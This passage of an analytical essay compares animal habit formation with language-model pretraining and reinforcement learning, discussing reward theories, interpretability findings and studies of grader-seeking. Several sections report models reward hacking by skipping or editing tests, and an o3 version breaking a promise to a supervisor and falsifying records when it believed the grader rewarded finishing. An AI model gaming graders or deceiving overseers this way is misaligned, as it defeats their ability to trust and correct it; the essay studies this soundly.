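But a reward that depends on the body doesn't by itself make a rat goal-directed. Suppose the rat learned to press when its shortfall was 6, so the cached value of pressing is 20. If it relies on that value when it is full, it will press, eat and get a reward of −4 before the value starts to fall. To avoid that press, it has to predict that pressing will bring a pellet and work out how the pellet would affect its body now. Keramati and Gutkin outline a model-based agent that does this, though they use a model-free one for most of their simulations.

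A full rat may also stop pressing without predicting any outcome. The incentive salience theory holds that the brain multiplies a stored value by the animal's present need, which would be zero in a full rat, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) likewise proposes a way for bodily state to adjust learned values. This mechanism would not stop a rat from pressing for pellets it had come to find sickening, because the rat would still be hungry. Illness is therefore a stricter test than fullness of whether the rat predicts a particular outcome.

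### Byrnes's two subsystems

Food is a fairly easy case, since the body can sense how much energy it has. It is harder to explain how inherited circuits could make a person care about things that didn't exist when those circuits evolved, such as a colleague's opinion of a podcast appearance. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed an answer, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone presents in an essay for Asterisk.

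Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which change much less during life. It produces innate reactions and the signals that train the learning subsystem. It also does some simple sensory processing of its own, and includes a visual area that can detect faces and threats without the cortex.

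Byrnes connects the two with what he calls Thought Assessors, circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone used the example of a spider to explain them in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. When something small and dark skitters towards a person, they flinch by instinct. Another circuit then learns to predict the flinch from other activity in the brain, including whatever represents the idea of a spider. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" can trigger the prediction, although no inherited circuit recognizes them.

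If this is right, a newly learned fact can change how a person or animal feels about an outcome before it happens. When a rat thinks of a pellet, the thought might activate a circuit that predicts nausea, which would make pressing less attractive. Applying Byrnes's account to devaluation is an extrapolation, but it would explain how the brain can evaluate an outcome it has only imagined, which the homeostatic formula leaves out.

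Marblestone places more emphasis on the training signals. Developers train language models with a few simple objectives, such as predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have given different parts of the brain many specialized objectives that switch on at different ages. Marblestone calls this a personal hunch and Byrnes's theory "very speculative", and the essay describes the theory's details as far from validated.

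A 2023 study of mice found that a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if much of the brain's detailed evolved design were there, but it doesn't show what the cells do. Songbirds provide better evidence. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and when it sings, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. So a brain can compute reward from something it has learned, and can change the computation to suit the occasion. The broad claim that animals inherit many sources of reward is well supported, but neither finding tests whether Thought Assessors exist, and Byrnes's account of how abstract ideas connect to those sources remains a conjecture.

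### A score that acts only during training

In a language model's post-training, the reward is usually just a number that the learning rule uses to scale changes to the weights. The model doesn't receive this number as input. Similarly, the penalty in pretraining only determines how the weights change.

Developers choose what produces the reward and can replace it during training. After release, normally nothing produces a reward. Some companies use other software to monitor a deployed model, but this doesn't immediately change what the model has learned.

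Developers choose this arrangement. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), for example, artificial agents learn from a reward that depends on simulated internal states. An agent that can sense its own energy level could learn to stop eating when it is full. But if its developers then froze its weights and removed the reward calculation, it could not evaluate a new kind of food unless its network had learned an equivalent calculation.

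Suppose a developer decides after training that an outcome should earn nothing and changes the grader accordingly. The model will go on exactly as before, whether it is habitual or goal-directed, because the change hasn't reached it. To devalue an outcome for a model, an experimenter has to put something in its prompt or change its weights. The available methods test different things:

| How the experimenter changes the outcome's worth | What it shows if the model changes its behavior |
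|---|---|
| The prompt states that the outcome is now worthless | The model can use a stated preference, though it may just be following an instruction |
| The prompt contains a fact that makes the outcome worthless | The model can work out a change in worth from what it knows |
| Further training on documents that describe the change, with no examples of how to act | A new belief can alter the model's actions without practice |
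| Further reinforcement learning with the new reward | The learning rule works, since a habit would change too |

The last method resembles leaving the dispenser connected to the lever, so it can't distinguish a habit from a goal-directed action. The third method is closest to what Adams and Dickinson did, because their rats learned to associate the pellets with illness while the lever was out of reach.

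These methods also require the experimenter to decide which outcome to devalue. For a rat it is the food pellet, but for a model that fixes software it could be a working program, a satisfied user or a high score from the grader. If the model's only goal were to produce working programs, changing the scores would not affect its behavior, and an experimenter who assumed its goal was high scores would wrongly classify that behavior as habitual.

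### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In an influential essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimizers. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent wouldn't have to represent reward explicitly. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning agents as trying to maximize reward, and many people who worry about AI have inferred that a very capable agent would want reward above all, an inference Turner disputes.

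Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the robot's success, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button at the time, training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. The robot may later discover the button and what it does, but pressing it would only reinforce pressing it, and nothing in the robot's history has made that attractive. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens particular computations, and what the agent ends up pursuing depends on which ones.

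Turner argues that selecting the agents that get the most reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, but people want many other things, and some prefer not to have children.

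Mathematical proofs also show that certain learning rules eventually find the policy that earns the most reward, provided the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that a real agent can't do this, since some actions would destroy it. An agent that already cares about clearing up trash would also have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could train the agent to care about something else.

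Turner's robot could still be goal-directed rather than habitual. It might plan carefully to get trash into bins and change its plan when somebody moves the bins. Reward would play roughly the role for this robot that dopamine plays for a rat, as a signal that shapes what it pursues. Binned trash would be the outcome it pursues, as a food pellet is for the rat.

In September 2023, Turner narrowed the argument to model-free policy-gradient training. An agent that explicitly searches for the actions with the most predicted reward does pursue reward, or at least its own prediction of it. Turner made a concession in 2025 that matters more for language models, admitting to not having appreciated that pretraining would give a model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning began. Turner also accepted that training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts. Unlike the robot in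 the example, which starts with no concept of a button, a language model has already been trained on text about graders, reward functions and how developers train language models.

Several researchers had already disagreed in replies to the original essay:

- **Paul Christiano** argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favor systems that do so. Limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.
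- **Lukas Finnveden** gave the example of training on human ratings, where a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what will please the rater.
- **Jacob Cannell** thought that an agent able to foresee the effects of its own training would also foresee the reward, and would go for it unless it had some other reason not to. Turner answered that people recognized vices as traps long before they knew anything about reward circuits.
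- **Byrnes** would have softened the claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. If an agent comes to care about the task early on and understands its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how trained systems can acquire aims of their own, had already made the basic point, one of its co-authors replied.

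Christiano and Finnveden's objection is strongest where the grader makes predictable mistakes. Suppose that honest work passes 95% of the time and work aimed at the grader passes 98% of the time. Training would steadily favor the second, and over millions of episodes that may be enough for a model to learn it. If both passed equally often, training would favor neither, and which one a model learned would depend on which was easier for it or which it happened to try first. Turner seems right that reward doesn't automatically become a goal, but how often it does in practice remains open, particularly in systems that already have a concept of a grader.

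### A sense of being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something like reward inside a trained model, the small open model Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph after the player discovers the criterion and compared the model's average activity before and after the text that satisfied it. The difference is a direction in the model's activity, which they call the value axis.

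Although the direction came from a guessing game, it also applied to other tasks. Activity along it was higher for correct programs than for corrupted ones, and dropped just before the model abandoned an approach to a math problem. When the researchers increased this activity, the model was more likely to say that its answer was right and less likely to backtrack. When they reduced it, the model questioned itself more and filled its programs with rambling comments.

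Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, using pairs of better and worse responses. The preferred word scored highest on the axis among the options in 21% of trials before this training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When the researchers told 20 of these models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models also wrote fewer comments in their programs, as if more confident about the code.

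Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable the word is. Raising the axis on an option in the user's message didn't make the model choose that option more often, which is evidence against the idea that the model likes the word. In reinforcement learning terms, the axis looks more like a value, which is a forecast of success, than like the reward being forecast. Confidence about reaching an outcome doesn't explain why an agent would want it, and devaluation tests whether the agent wants it.

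Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, drew a closer comparison with the brain. They trained a small network to predict from a language model's activity whether the model would answer correctly, and found that the network could do this using less than 1% of the units in a layer. They call these units "value neurons". They call another set "dopamine neurons" because its activity reflects changes in the chance of success, rising after a crucial step and falling after a mistake.

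When Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer, a model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of random units made almost no difference, and the model's recall of facts suffered little when value neurons were switched off. But these results don't establish that the neurons represented value, since switching off any units that reasoning depends on would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the chosen units may simply overlap with unusually active ones.

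In a third study, *How's it going*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) examined what reward adds to a model when nothing about the task is naturally good or bad. They trained language models in a maze where reaching one emoji brought a reward and reaching another brought a punishment. They chose dull office items for the emoji, such as a ruler and a card index. The models' activity differed depending on which emoji they were heading for, and it differed along a direction that also affected unrelated tasks. When activity was pushed towards the punished end, the models made negative statements, refused requests and backtracked excessively.

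The same direction produced these effects in models that had never seen the maze, so reward seems to have used something already in the models. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* also reports that the effects largely persisted when training on examples replaced reinforcement learning. Han doubts that the models came to like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, although the study didn't test this rigorously. These three studies make it quite likely that language models keep track of how well they are doing, but they provide almost no evidence that a particular outcome acquires a value the model can later revise.

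### Whether models work for their graders

A model might instead treat a grader's approval as the outcome it seeks. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post for OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that models increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or supervised as reinforcement learning progressed. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply, quotes the post's statement that successful reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) stayed very low throughout. Thinking about a grader is also compatible with wanting to do the job well.

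Reward hacking isn't conclusive evidence that a model is pursuing reward either. A model that always sets the testing software to skip difficult tests gets reward without completing the task, which is the choice that defines Turner's reward optimizer. But it might do this out of habit, because skipping tests worked before, and continue after skipping no longer earns reward. If it is pursuing reward, its behavior should change when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change.

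Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing models' beliefs. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fake news articles, memos and papers describing what graders reward and what somebody else prefers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which graders favored one style of code and users favored another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so neither copy could imitate that behavior. If the two copies then wrote code differently, the direction of the difference showed whose preference had more influence.

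The design must give the grader preferences that conflict with somebody else's. In early trials with only one set of preferences, models tended to treat those preferences as shared by everyone, so a model that switched style might have been trying to please the user.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and the documents for the other reversed these roles.

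| Version of o3, before safety training | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A simple habit of finishing tasks can't explain the late version's results, because its behavior changed without any new practice in keeping or breaking promises. In one transcript the researchers selected as an example, the model recalled that leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would run tests and fail an unfinished program, and then broke its promise. Results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify records. On questions of coding style, the grader's influence also grew across four versions of o3. The influence of users, leaders and a fictional European law changed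 comparatively little relative to one another.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning on programming problems. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them. The reason the effect was so much smaller in Kimi is less clear, although Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that Kimi took to cheating less readily.

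These results count against Turner's prediction that reward would be at most a minor motive, at least for language models under heavy reinforcement learning. They fit Christiano's expectation that training would favor systems that aim at the grader once they know enough to do so. But the evidence of growth over time comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. The released o3 was a different system. It scored lower than the earlier versions on a simple test of reasoning about reward, and a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* suggests that safety training may explain the difference.

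Anthropic has found related behavior in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite its report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation influenced what the model did.

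It is harder to say whether a model that follows its grader is goal-directed in the rats' sense. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to many graders with different requirements, so "find out what the grader rewards and do it" could become a practiced response, much as hunger can come to help trigger the habit of opening a fridge. The experiment with promises makes this less plausible, since the model had to recall the grader's preference from its training and apply it to a new situation. However, the documents changed only what would win approval. The closest equivalent to making the pellets sickening would be to change the value of approval.

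Højmark and colleagues' definition covers models that value approval for its own sake as well as those that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. A model with another purpose should stop seeking approval once it believes that graders can no longer affect it, while one that values approval for its own sake might keep trying to please a grader even if nobody will ever use the scores.

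## Pretraining by imitation compared with the way animals form habits

Language models are pretrained without reward, before any graders are involved, so theories in which reward builds habits don't describe pretraining well. But some researchers think animals form habits without reward too, by repeating an action often enough in the same situation. The learning rule they propose is very close to the one developers use in pretraining. The main difference is that an animal repeats its own actions, while a language model learns from text that people wrote.

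### Copying an expert without knowing the reward

In imitation learning, a learner gets records of what an expert did in various situations and tries to act the same way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need*, study the simplest method, behavior cloning, which turns imitation into a prediction problem. The records list situations and the expert's actions but no rewards, and the learner looks for the policy that minimizes

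$$\sum_{\text{records}}\;\sum_{\text{steps}}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

This formula is the pretraining penalty when $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token. Foster and colleagues note that language modeling is based on this method. The experts are the people who wrote the training text, and the formula has no term for what they hoped to achieve by writing it.

Researchers long suspected that behavior cloning would work badly over many steps, because one small mistake can put the copy in a situation the expert never faced, where it makes more mistakes. Foster and colleagues prove that the logarithm in the formula largely prevents this. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the copy falls short of the expert's expected total reward $J$ by at most

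$$J(\text{expert})-J(\text{copy})\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the maximum reward per episode, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, an $R$ of 1, a $\delta$ of 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the copy loses at most 0.014. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the episodes, as long as $R$ stays the same. The guarantee is weaker for experts who act partly at random, as writers do, because the loss may then shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

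The bound applies to any reward within the range, so a learner that imitates the expert can do almost as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without ever finding out what that reward is. This fits Sutton's view that imitation doesn't supply a goal, but it also means that a system can become competent at reaching an outcome without having a goal.

### Habits without reward

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig set out the value-free theory of habit in *Habits without values*. In their model, performing an action in a situation directly strengthens the tendency to repeat it there, regardless of the outcome. A separate goal-directed controller uses values to choose actions. If it keeps choosing the same action, the habit controller learns that action too and gradually gains influence over behavior.

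*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* gives an equation for habit strength and credits it to Miller and colleagues. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* spells out a version for choices between several actions. If the animal takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the strength $H$ of every available action $k$ changes as follows:

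$$H(s,k)\leftarrow H(s,k)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}(k=a)-H(s,k)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(k=a)$ is 1 for the action the animal took and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose pressing a lever starts with a strength of 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. One press raises the strength to 0.55, ten in a row raise it to 0.83, and twenty raise it to 0.94. Early repetitions add the most, which matches people's reports of how their own habits grow.

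This rule does not include reward, so making the pellets sickening does not change the strength of pressing. Miller and colleagues illustrate the rule's effects with a simulation in which action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed controller soon learns that B is better, but the habit controller keeps favoring A long after the swap, until the goal-directed controller has chosen B consistently for some time.

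### The same error in pretraining

We can compare this rule with pretraining by working out how the pretraining loss changes a network's output. A language model computes a score $z_k$ for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the next token in the text is $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$. The direction that lowers it fastest changes each score in proportion to

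$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k}=\mathbf{1}(k=y)-p_k$$

This is the bracketed expression in the habit rule, with the model's probability in place of the habit strength. Both rules correct the learner using the action taken minus the action predicted.

Suppose that the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and that only three tokens can follow. The model gives "mat" the highest probability, but the text continues with "floor". Both rules in the table start from the same numbers and use a step size of 0.1.

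| | mat | floor | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Taken | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Taken minus predicted | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| After the habit rule | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| After a pretraining step on the scores | 0.479 | 0.324 | 0.197 |

The results differ because the habit rule changes the strengths directly, while pretraining changes the scores from which the probabilities are computed. With enough examples and small steps, both rules settle on how often each action occurs in that situation. A rule that updates cached values couldn't use this example, because nobody has said whether "floor" was a good choice.

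The calculation covers only the last step of the network's computation. The habit rule keeps a separate number for every action in every situation, so it has no learned numbers for a new situation. In a language model, the error also changes the weights that produced the scores, and the model uses those same weights for every other sentence. A network can reduce its errors by memorizing phrases, but also by learning grammar, arithmetic or what people tend to do when their plans fail. The two rules can therefore produce very different policies, even though they use the same error.

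### A signal for unexpected actions in mice

If a brain learns by the value-free rule, some signal in it should encode the difference between the action taken and the action predicted. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in mice. Each mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and went left or right for water depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. The study focused on the tail of the striatum, a region at the back of the same structure that includes the dorsolateral striatum.

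Dopamine in this region rose when a mouse turned towards the opposite side of its body, and hardly responded to reward. Three further observations suggest that the signal reflects how unexpected the movement is:

- It shrank as the mice learned which way each sound would send them (nine mice).
- It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound and the mice made the same movement (six mice).
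- It didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than the mice expected.

In the ventral striatum, by contrast, dopamine behaved like the familiar error in predicting reward.

To test whether mice need the signal to learn, the researchers then destroyed the tail of the striatum in 11 mice before training. These mice learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance than 10 controls. Removing only the dopamine neurons that supply the region had a similar effect (9 mice and 5 controls). In other mice, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release there as the animal chose a side. Over a session, the mice came to favor the side that the stimulation reinforced, at both the weaker (10 mice) and stronger (7 mice) light settings. The stimulation didn't alter the choice on the trial in which it occurred, and mice didn't seek out or avoid places where they received it.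 The stimulation therefore seems to have strengthened the link between sound and movement without being pleasant or unpleasant.

Control of the task also moved to this region during training. Silencing it had no significant effect early on, but the effect grew once mice got more than about 65% of trials right. Greenstreet and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a computer model with two controllers, one that learned from reward and one that learned from repetition. The repetition controller couldn't learn the task alone, because the simulated mouse began by choosing sides at random and then repeated those choices. The reward controller could learn alone, but both together learned faster.

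These experiments provide strong evidence that a value-free teaching signal exists in mice. The evidence that it produces habits in the psychologists' sense is weaker, because Greenstreet and colleagues rely on models to link the signal to insensitivity to devaluation. The same region also responds to threats such as loud sounds, as it did in these mice, and it is still unclear how the two kinds of signal work together.

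### Repetition in people

Human learning from reward may also depend on repetition more than it appears to. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) analyzed seven datasets with 594 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. People could hold the answers for two or three pictures in working memory but mostly couldn't for six, so a slower kind of learning should have become visible with six.

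Each picture had two wrong keys, which allowed Collins to check whether people learned from mistakes. The more often a wrong key has failed, the more someone who learns cached values should avoid it. People did this when there were few pictures, but showed no sign of it in four of the five datasets with sets of six. Late in learning, people in two datasets were more likely to repeat an old mistake than to press the other wrong key. The model that fitted best combined working memory with a habit process that made people more likely to repeat whichever key they had pressed, right or wrong.

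The habit process performs at chance on its own. In Collins's simulations of a simpler task, it came to favor the better option once working memory guided about half of the choices, and its behavior then looked much like reward learning. Researchers could have confused the two in many experiments. *Hybrid neural-cognitive models*, an analysis of a large dataset of human choices, also found evidence against models that only update a running prediction of reward, and for more flexible memory. Collins doesn't rule out that cached values play some part, since a model that combined them with working memory and habit could reproduce the pattern of errors, although it fitted less well overall.

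Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, separated the effect of repetition from the effect of reward. For five days, 213 people chose between shapes worth fixed numbers of points. Some pairs of shapes were worth the same, but one shape in the pair usually appeared beside a worse shape and the other beside a better one, so people chose the first far more often. When the two later appeared together, people tended to pick the one they had chosen more. This effect was about a tenth as large as the effect of a difference in points.

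Another of their tasks is closer to pretraining, because participants performed actions that someone else had selected and received no reward. On each trial, they saw two figures and were instructed to choose the one with a frame around it. The only feedback was confirmation that the computer had registered the key press. For one pair of figures, the frame marked the same one 80% of the time over 600 trials. When participants could later choose freely, they slightly favored that figure (p = 0.039), but they weren't significantly faster to choose it and didn't like it more.

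The modeling in this study was also less favorable to the theory than Collins's. In Nebe and colleagues' preregistered comparison, a model of reward learning alone fitted best overall, with strong evidence for it in 159 people and for a model combining reward and repetition in 18. They later added a version of the combined model in which more weight on repetition meant less on reward, and this reversed the result for almost everyone. Scores on six tasks meant to measure habit were nearly unrelated to one another. The evidence from people supports the existence of value-free learning but does not show how much of everyday habit such learning explains.

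### Routines that serve a goal

*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) proposes instead that habits are sequences of actions, joined by practice, that an animal selects and runs as a unit. A rat that has pressed a lever and then walked to the food tray thousands of times may have merged the two into one routine. The rat evaluates the outcome of the routine before starting it, but not the outcome of each step.

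On this account, a habit can remain sensitive to devaluation. The animal may stop performing a sequence if the outcome of the whole sequence loses its value, but it carries on if the devalued outcome belongs to a step inside the sequence, because it doesn't take that outcome into account. A theory in which repetition alone builds habits doesn't predict this difference, because it gives each action a strength that doesn't depend on outcomes.

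Balleine and Dezfouli cite an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues in which rats sometimes pressed a lever and went straight to the food tray, and sometimes only pressed the lever. After devaluation, the combined routine declined less than the single presses. They also report that people playing a version of the two-step task often repeated both of their previous choices as a pair after a reward, even when a rare transition had taken them somewhere the second choice no longer made sense. People made the second choice in less than 379 milliseconds when they were completing such a pair and in more than 437 milliseconds otherwise. Of the models Balleine and Dezfouli compared, only one with built-in sequences could reproduce the second choices.

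Like de Wit and colleagues, they warn that continued pressing after devaluation may reflect poor goal-directed control rather than habit. They add that taking the lack of a difference between two groups as proof of habit treats a null result as a finding. A single measure of habit strength also seems too simple. Brain/MINDS's *How Two Brain Circuits Drive Habit Formation and Strength* (2026), a news report on recent research, describes one circuit that controls whether a behavior becomes a habit and another that controls how much of the behavior occurs.

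For a language model, the equivalent of a sequence might be a stock phrase or a familiar series of commands. An agent could choose to run a program's tests for the information they provide, then produce the tokens of the command by rote. Whether the agent seems habitual or goal-directed depends on whether an observer looks only at the tokens or only at the choice to run the tests. A devaluation experiment therefore has to target the outcome of the whole routine, which here is the information the tests provide.

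### Whose actions the learner repeats

The habit rule and the pretraining rule share an error term, but they get their actions from different places. Suppose an animal chooses each action with a probability equal to its habit strength. It takes action $k$ a fraction $p_k$ of the time, so the average correction is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(k=a)-p_k\right]=p_k-p_k=0$$

On average, this animal learns nothing from repetition alone, so the habit controllers in the simulations by Greenstreet and Collins stayed at chance until another process improved the choices. If the animal favors its strongest habit more heavily than this, the rule entrenches whatever the animal happened to do first.

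In pretraining, the writers of the training text choose the actions. If they choose token $k$ a fraction $q_k$ of the time and the model gives it probability $p_k$, the average correction is $q_k-p_k$, which is zero for every token only when the model's probabilities match theirs. In the example with the cat, if 60% of writers continue with "floor" and the model predicts 30%, the average correction is +0.3. The rule can therefore teach a language model a great deal, although it produces no average change in an animal that learns from its own actions. If the model learned from random samples of its own output instead, its average correction would also be zero.

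Animals and language models also learn in a different order. A mouse first learns by trial and error which port gives a reward, and repetition then makes the choice stable. A language model first copies an enormous number of actions it never tried, and is rewarded only afterwards, in post-training. An animal's habits preserve what worked for that animal, whereas pretraining teaches a model to reproduce what people wrote, including bad advice and descriptions of failure.

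Byrnes argues that human brains don't imitate the way pretraining does. A language model writes the tokens it predicts, so training it to expect certain words also trains it to produce them. In a person, expecting and acting are separate. Someone whose officemate swears constantly will learn to expect swearing, but this doesn't by itself make them swear, because a prediction about what they will hear doesn't contain commands to the tongue and throat. On Byrnes's account, people imitate when they want to, often because they admire somebody, and have to learn by practice which movements produce the right result.

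For example, the songbirds described earlier memorize a song before they learn to sing it. The separation may not be complete, because people also pick up accents and mannerisms without meaning to, though they never learn a whole language without making a sound. If Byrnes is right, calling pretraining "imitation" makes it sound more like childhood learning than it is, and the closest counterpart in an animal may be a habit controller copying the goal-directed controller in the same brain.

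### Copying people who had goals

Comparing pretraining with the way animals form habits raises a problem for anyone who expects a copy to be habitual. They might expect this because, in Miller's theory, the habit controller is insensitive to devaluation even though it copies a controller that is sensitive to it. A language model copies people, who are sensitive to devaluation, so we might expect the model to be insensitive too.

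The habit controller loses this sensitivity because of its input and its training. In a standard experiment, the situation consists of a lever and a box, and the pellet is worth having throughout training. Pressing is therefore always the right prediction, and nothing in the controller's input would show that the pellet had become sickening. In written text, by contrast, people's plans often go wrong, and writers often mention it.

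A language model can predict text about people's plans more accurately if its predictions depend on whether the outcome is still worth having. Suppose that in 90% of such passages the outcome is still worth having, and the person continues with the plan 95% of the time. In the other 10%, the outcome has lost its value, and the person continues only 5% of the time. A model that doesn't use the outcome's value does best by always giving continuation a probability of 0.86, and its average loss is 0.40 nats. A model that does use it can reach an average loss of 0.20 nats. So the pretraining loss, which contains no reward, still favors a network that changes its predictions when an outcome loses its value. If a system's predictions are also its actions, changing its predictions changes what it does.

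A model could get this improvement simply by learning separately that people pour away sour milk, leave closed shops and cancel trips to flooded towns. Each of these would be like the habit of opening the fridge only when hungry. But an outcome can lose its value in a practically unlimited number of ways, so a network with limited capacity might do better by learning something general about what people want and what they expect to happen. Experiments are needed to determine how far actual models have done this.

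Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the learner observes the same situation as the expert, but writers act on hunger, memories and plans that don't appear in the text. A model that can't infer why a character left the room can learn only how often characters leave rooms. Text also records many habits. If a tired commuter in a story drives to the office on a Sunday out of habit, a good model should predict that mistake. Even a model that imitated human writing perfectly would therefore be goal-directed in some passages and habitual in others.

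### What reward changes afterwards

Post-training by reward uses the same error as pretraining but multiplies it by a score. Suppose the model wrote "floor" in an answer that failed, and that answer has a weight of −0.77, as in the earlier example with three successes in eight attempts. The corrections for "mat", "floor" and "sofa" are then +0.39, −0.54 and +0.15. The model becomes less likely to write the word it has just written, which cannot happen under the value-free rule. At this stage the comparison with value-free habits no longer holds, and the comparison with learning from reward fits much better.

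Pretraining still limits what a model can learn from reward, because the rule can strengthen only what the model produces. If a pretrained model uses a successful method in one attempt out of ten, a batch of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including it. If it uses the method in one attempt out of a thousand, the chance is 0.8%. When all eight attempts fail, their scores are equal, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

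Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, a response whose reward is 1 higher than another's becomes 7.4 times more likely relative to it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to about 2%. A response that has zero probability under the starting policy stays at zero, whatever its reward. Depending on $\beta$ and the length of training, the result can range from a slightly adjusted imitator to a system that behaves very differently.

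This formula has a counterpart in theories of the brain, the idea mentioned by Greenstreet and colleagues that value-free associations act as a default and bias an animal's choice when it is unsure what its actions are worth. Pretraining supplies a similar default. But an animal can combine its default with a new estimate of value whenever it acts, while a released model can do this only if it has learned to.

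In the tests by Højmark and colleagues described in the previous section, the grader's preferences influenced o3 far more late in reinforcement learning than early in it, so imitation alone would describe the later version poorly. But Han and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that reward makes use of something already in the models. Neither study measured how much of a model's behavior comes from each stage of training, and the balance probably differs between a chatbot with light post-training and an agent trained for months on graded tasks.

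## Learning that stops at deployment

Developers usually finish training a model before the public uses it, however they combine imitation and reward. In animals, a habit forms over time in a single learner, as practice makes actions that began as goal-directed less sensitive to their outcomes. Adams's rats could make this change between their 100th and 500th rewarded lever presses. A released model may run the same command in a million conversations without any change to its weights. Any habits its weights contain were therefore present at release, and use alone can't add more.

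### Which parts of the comparison survive

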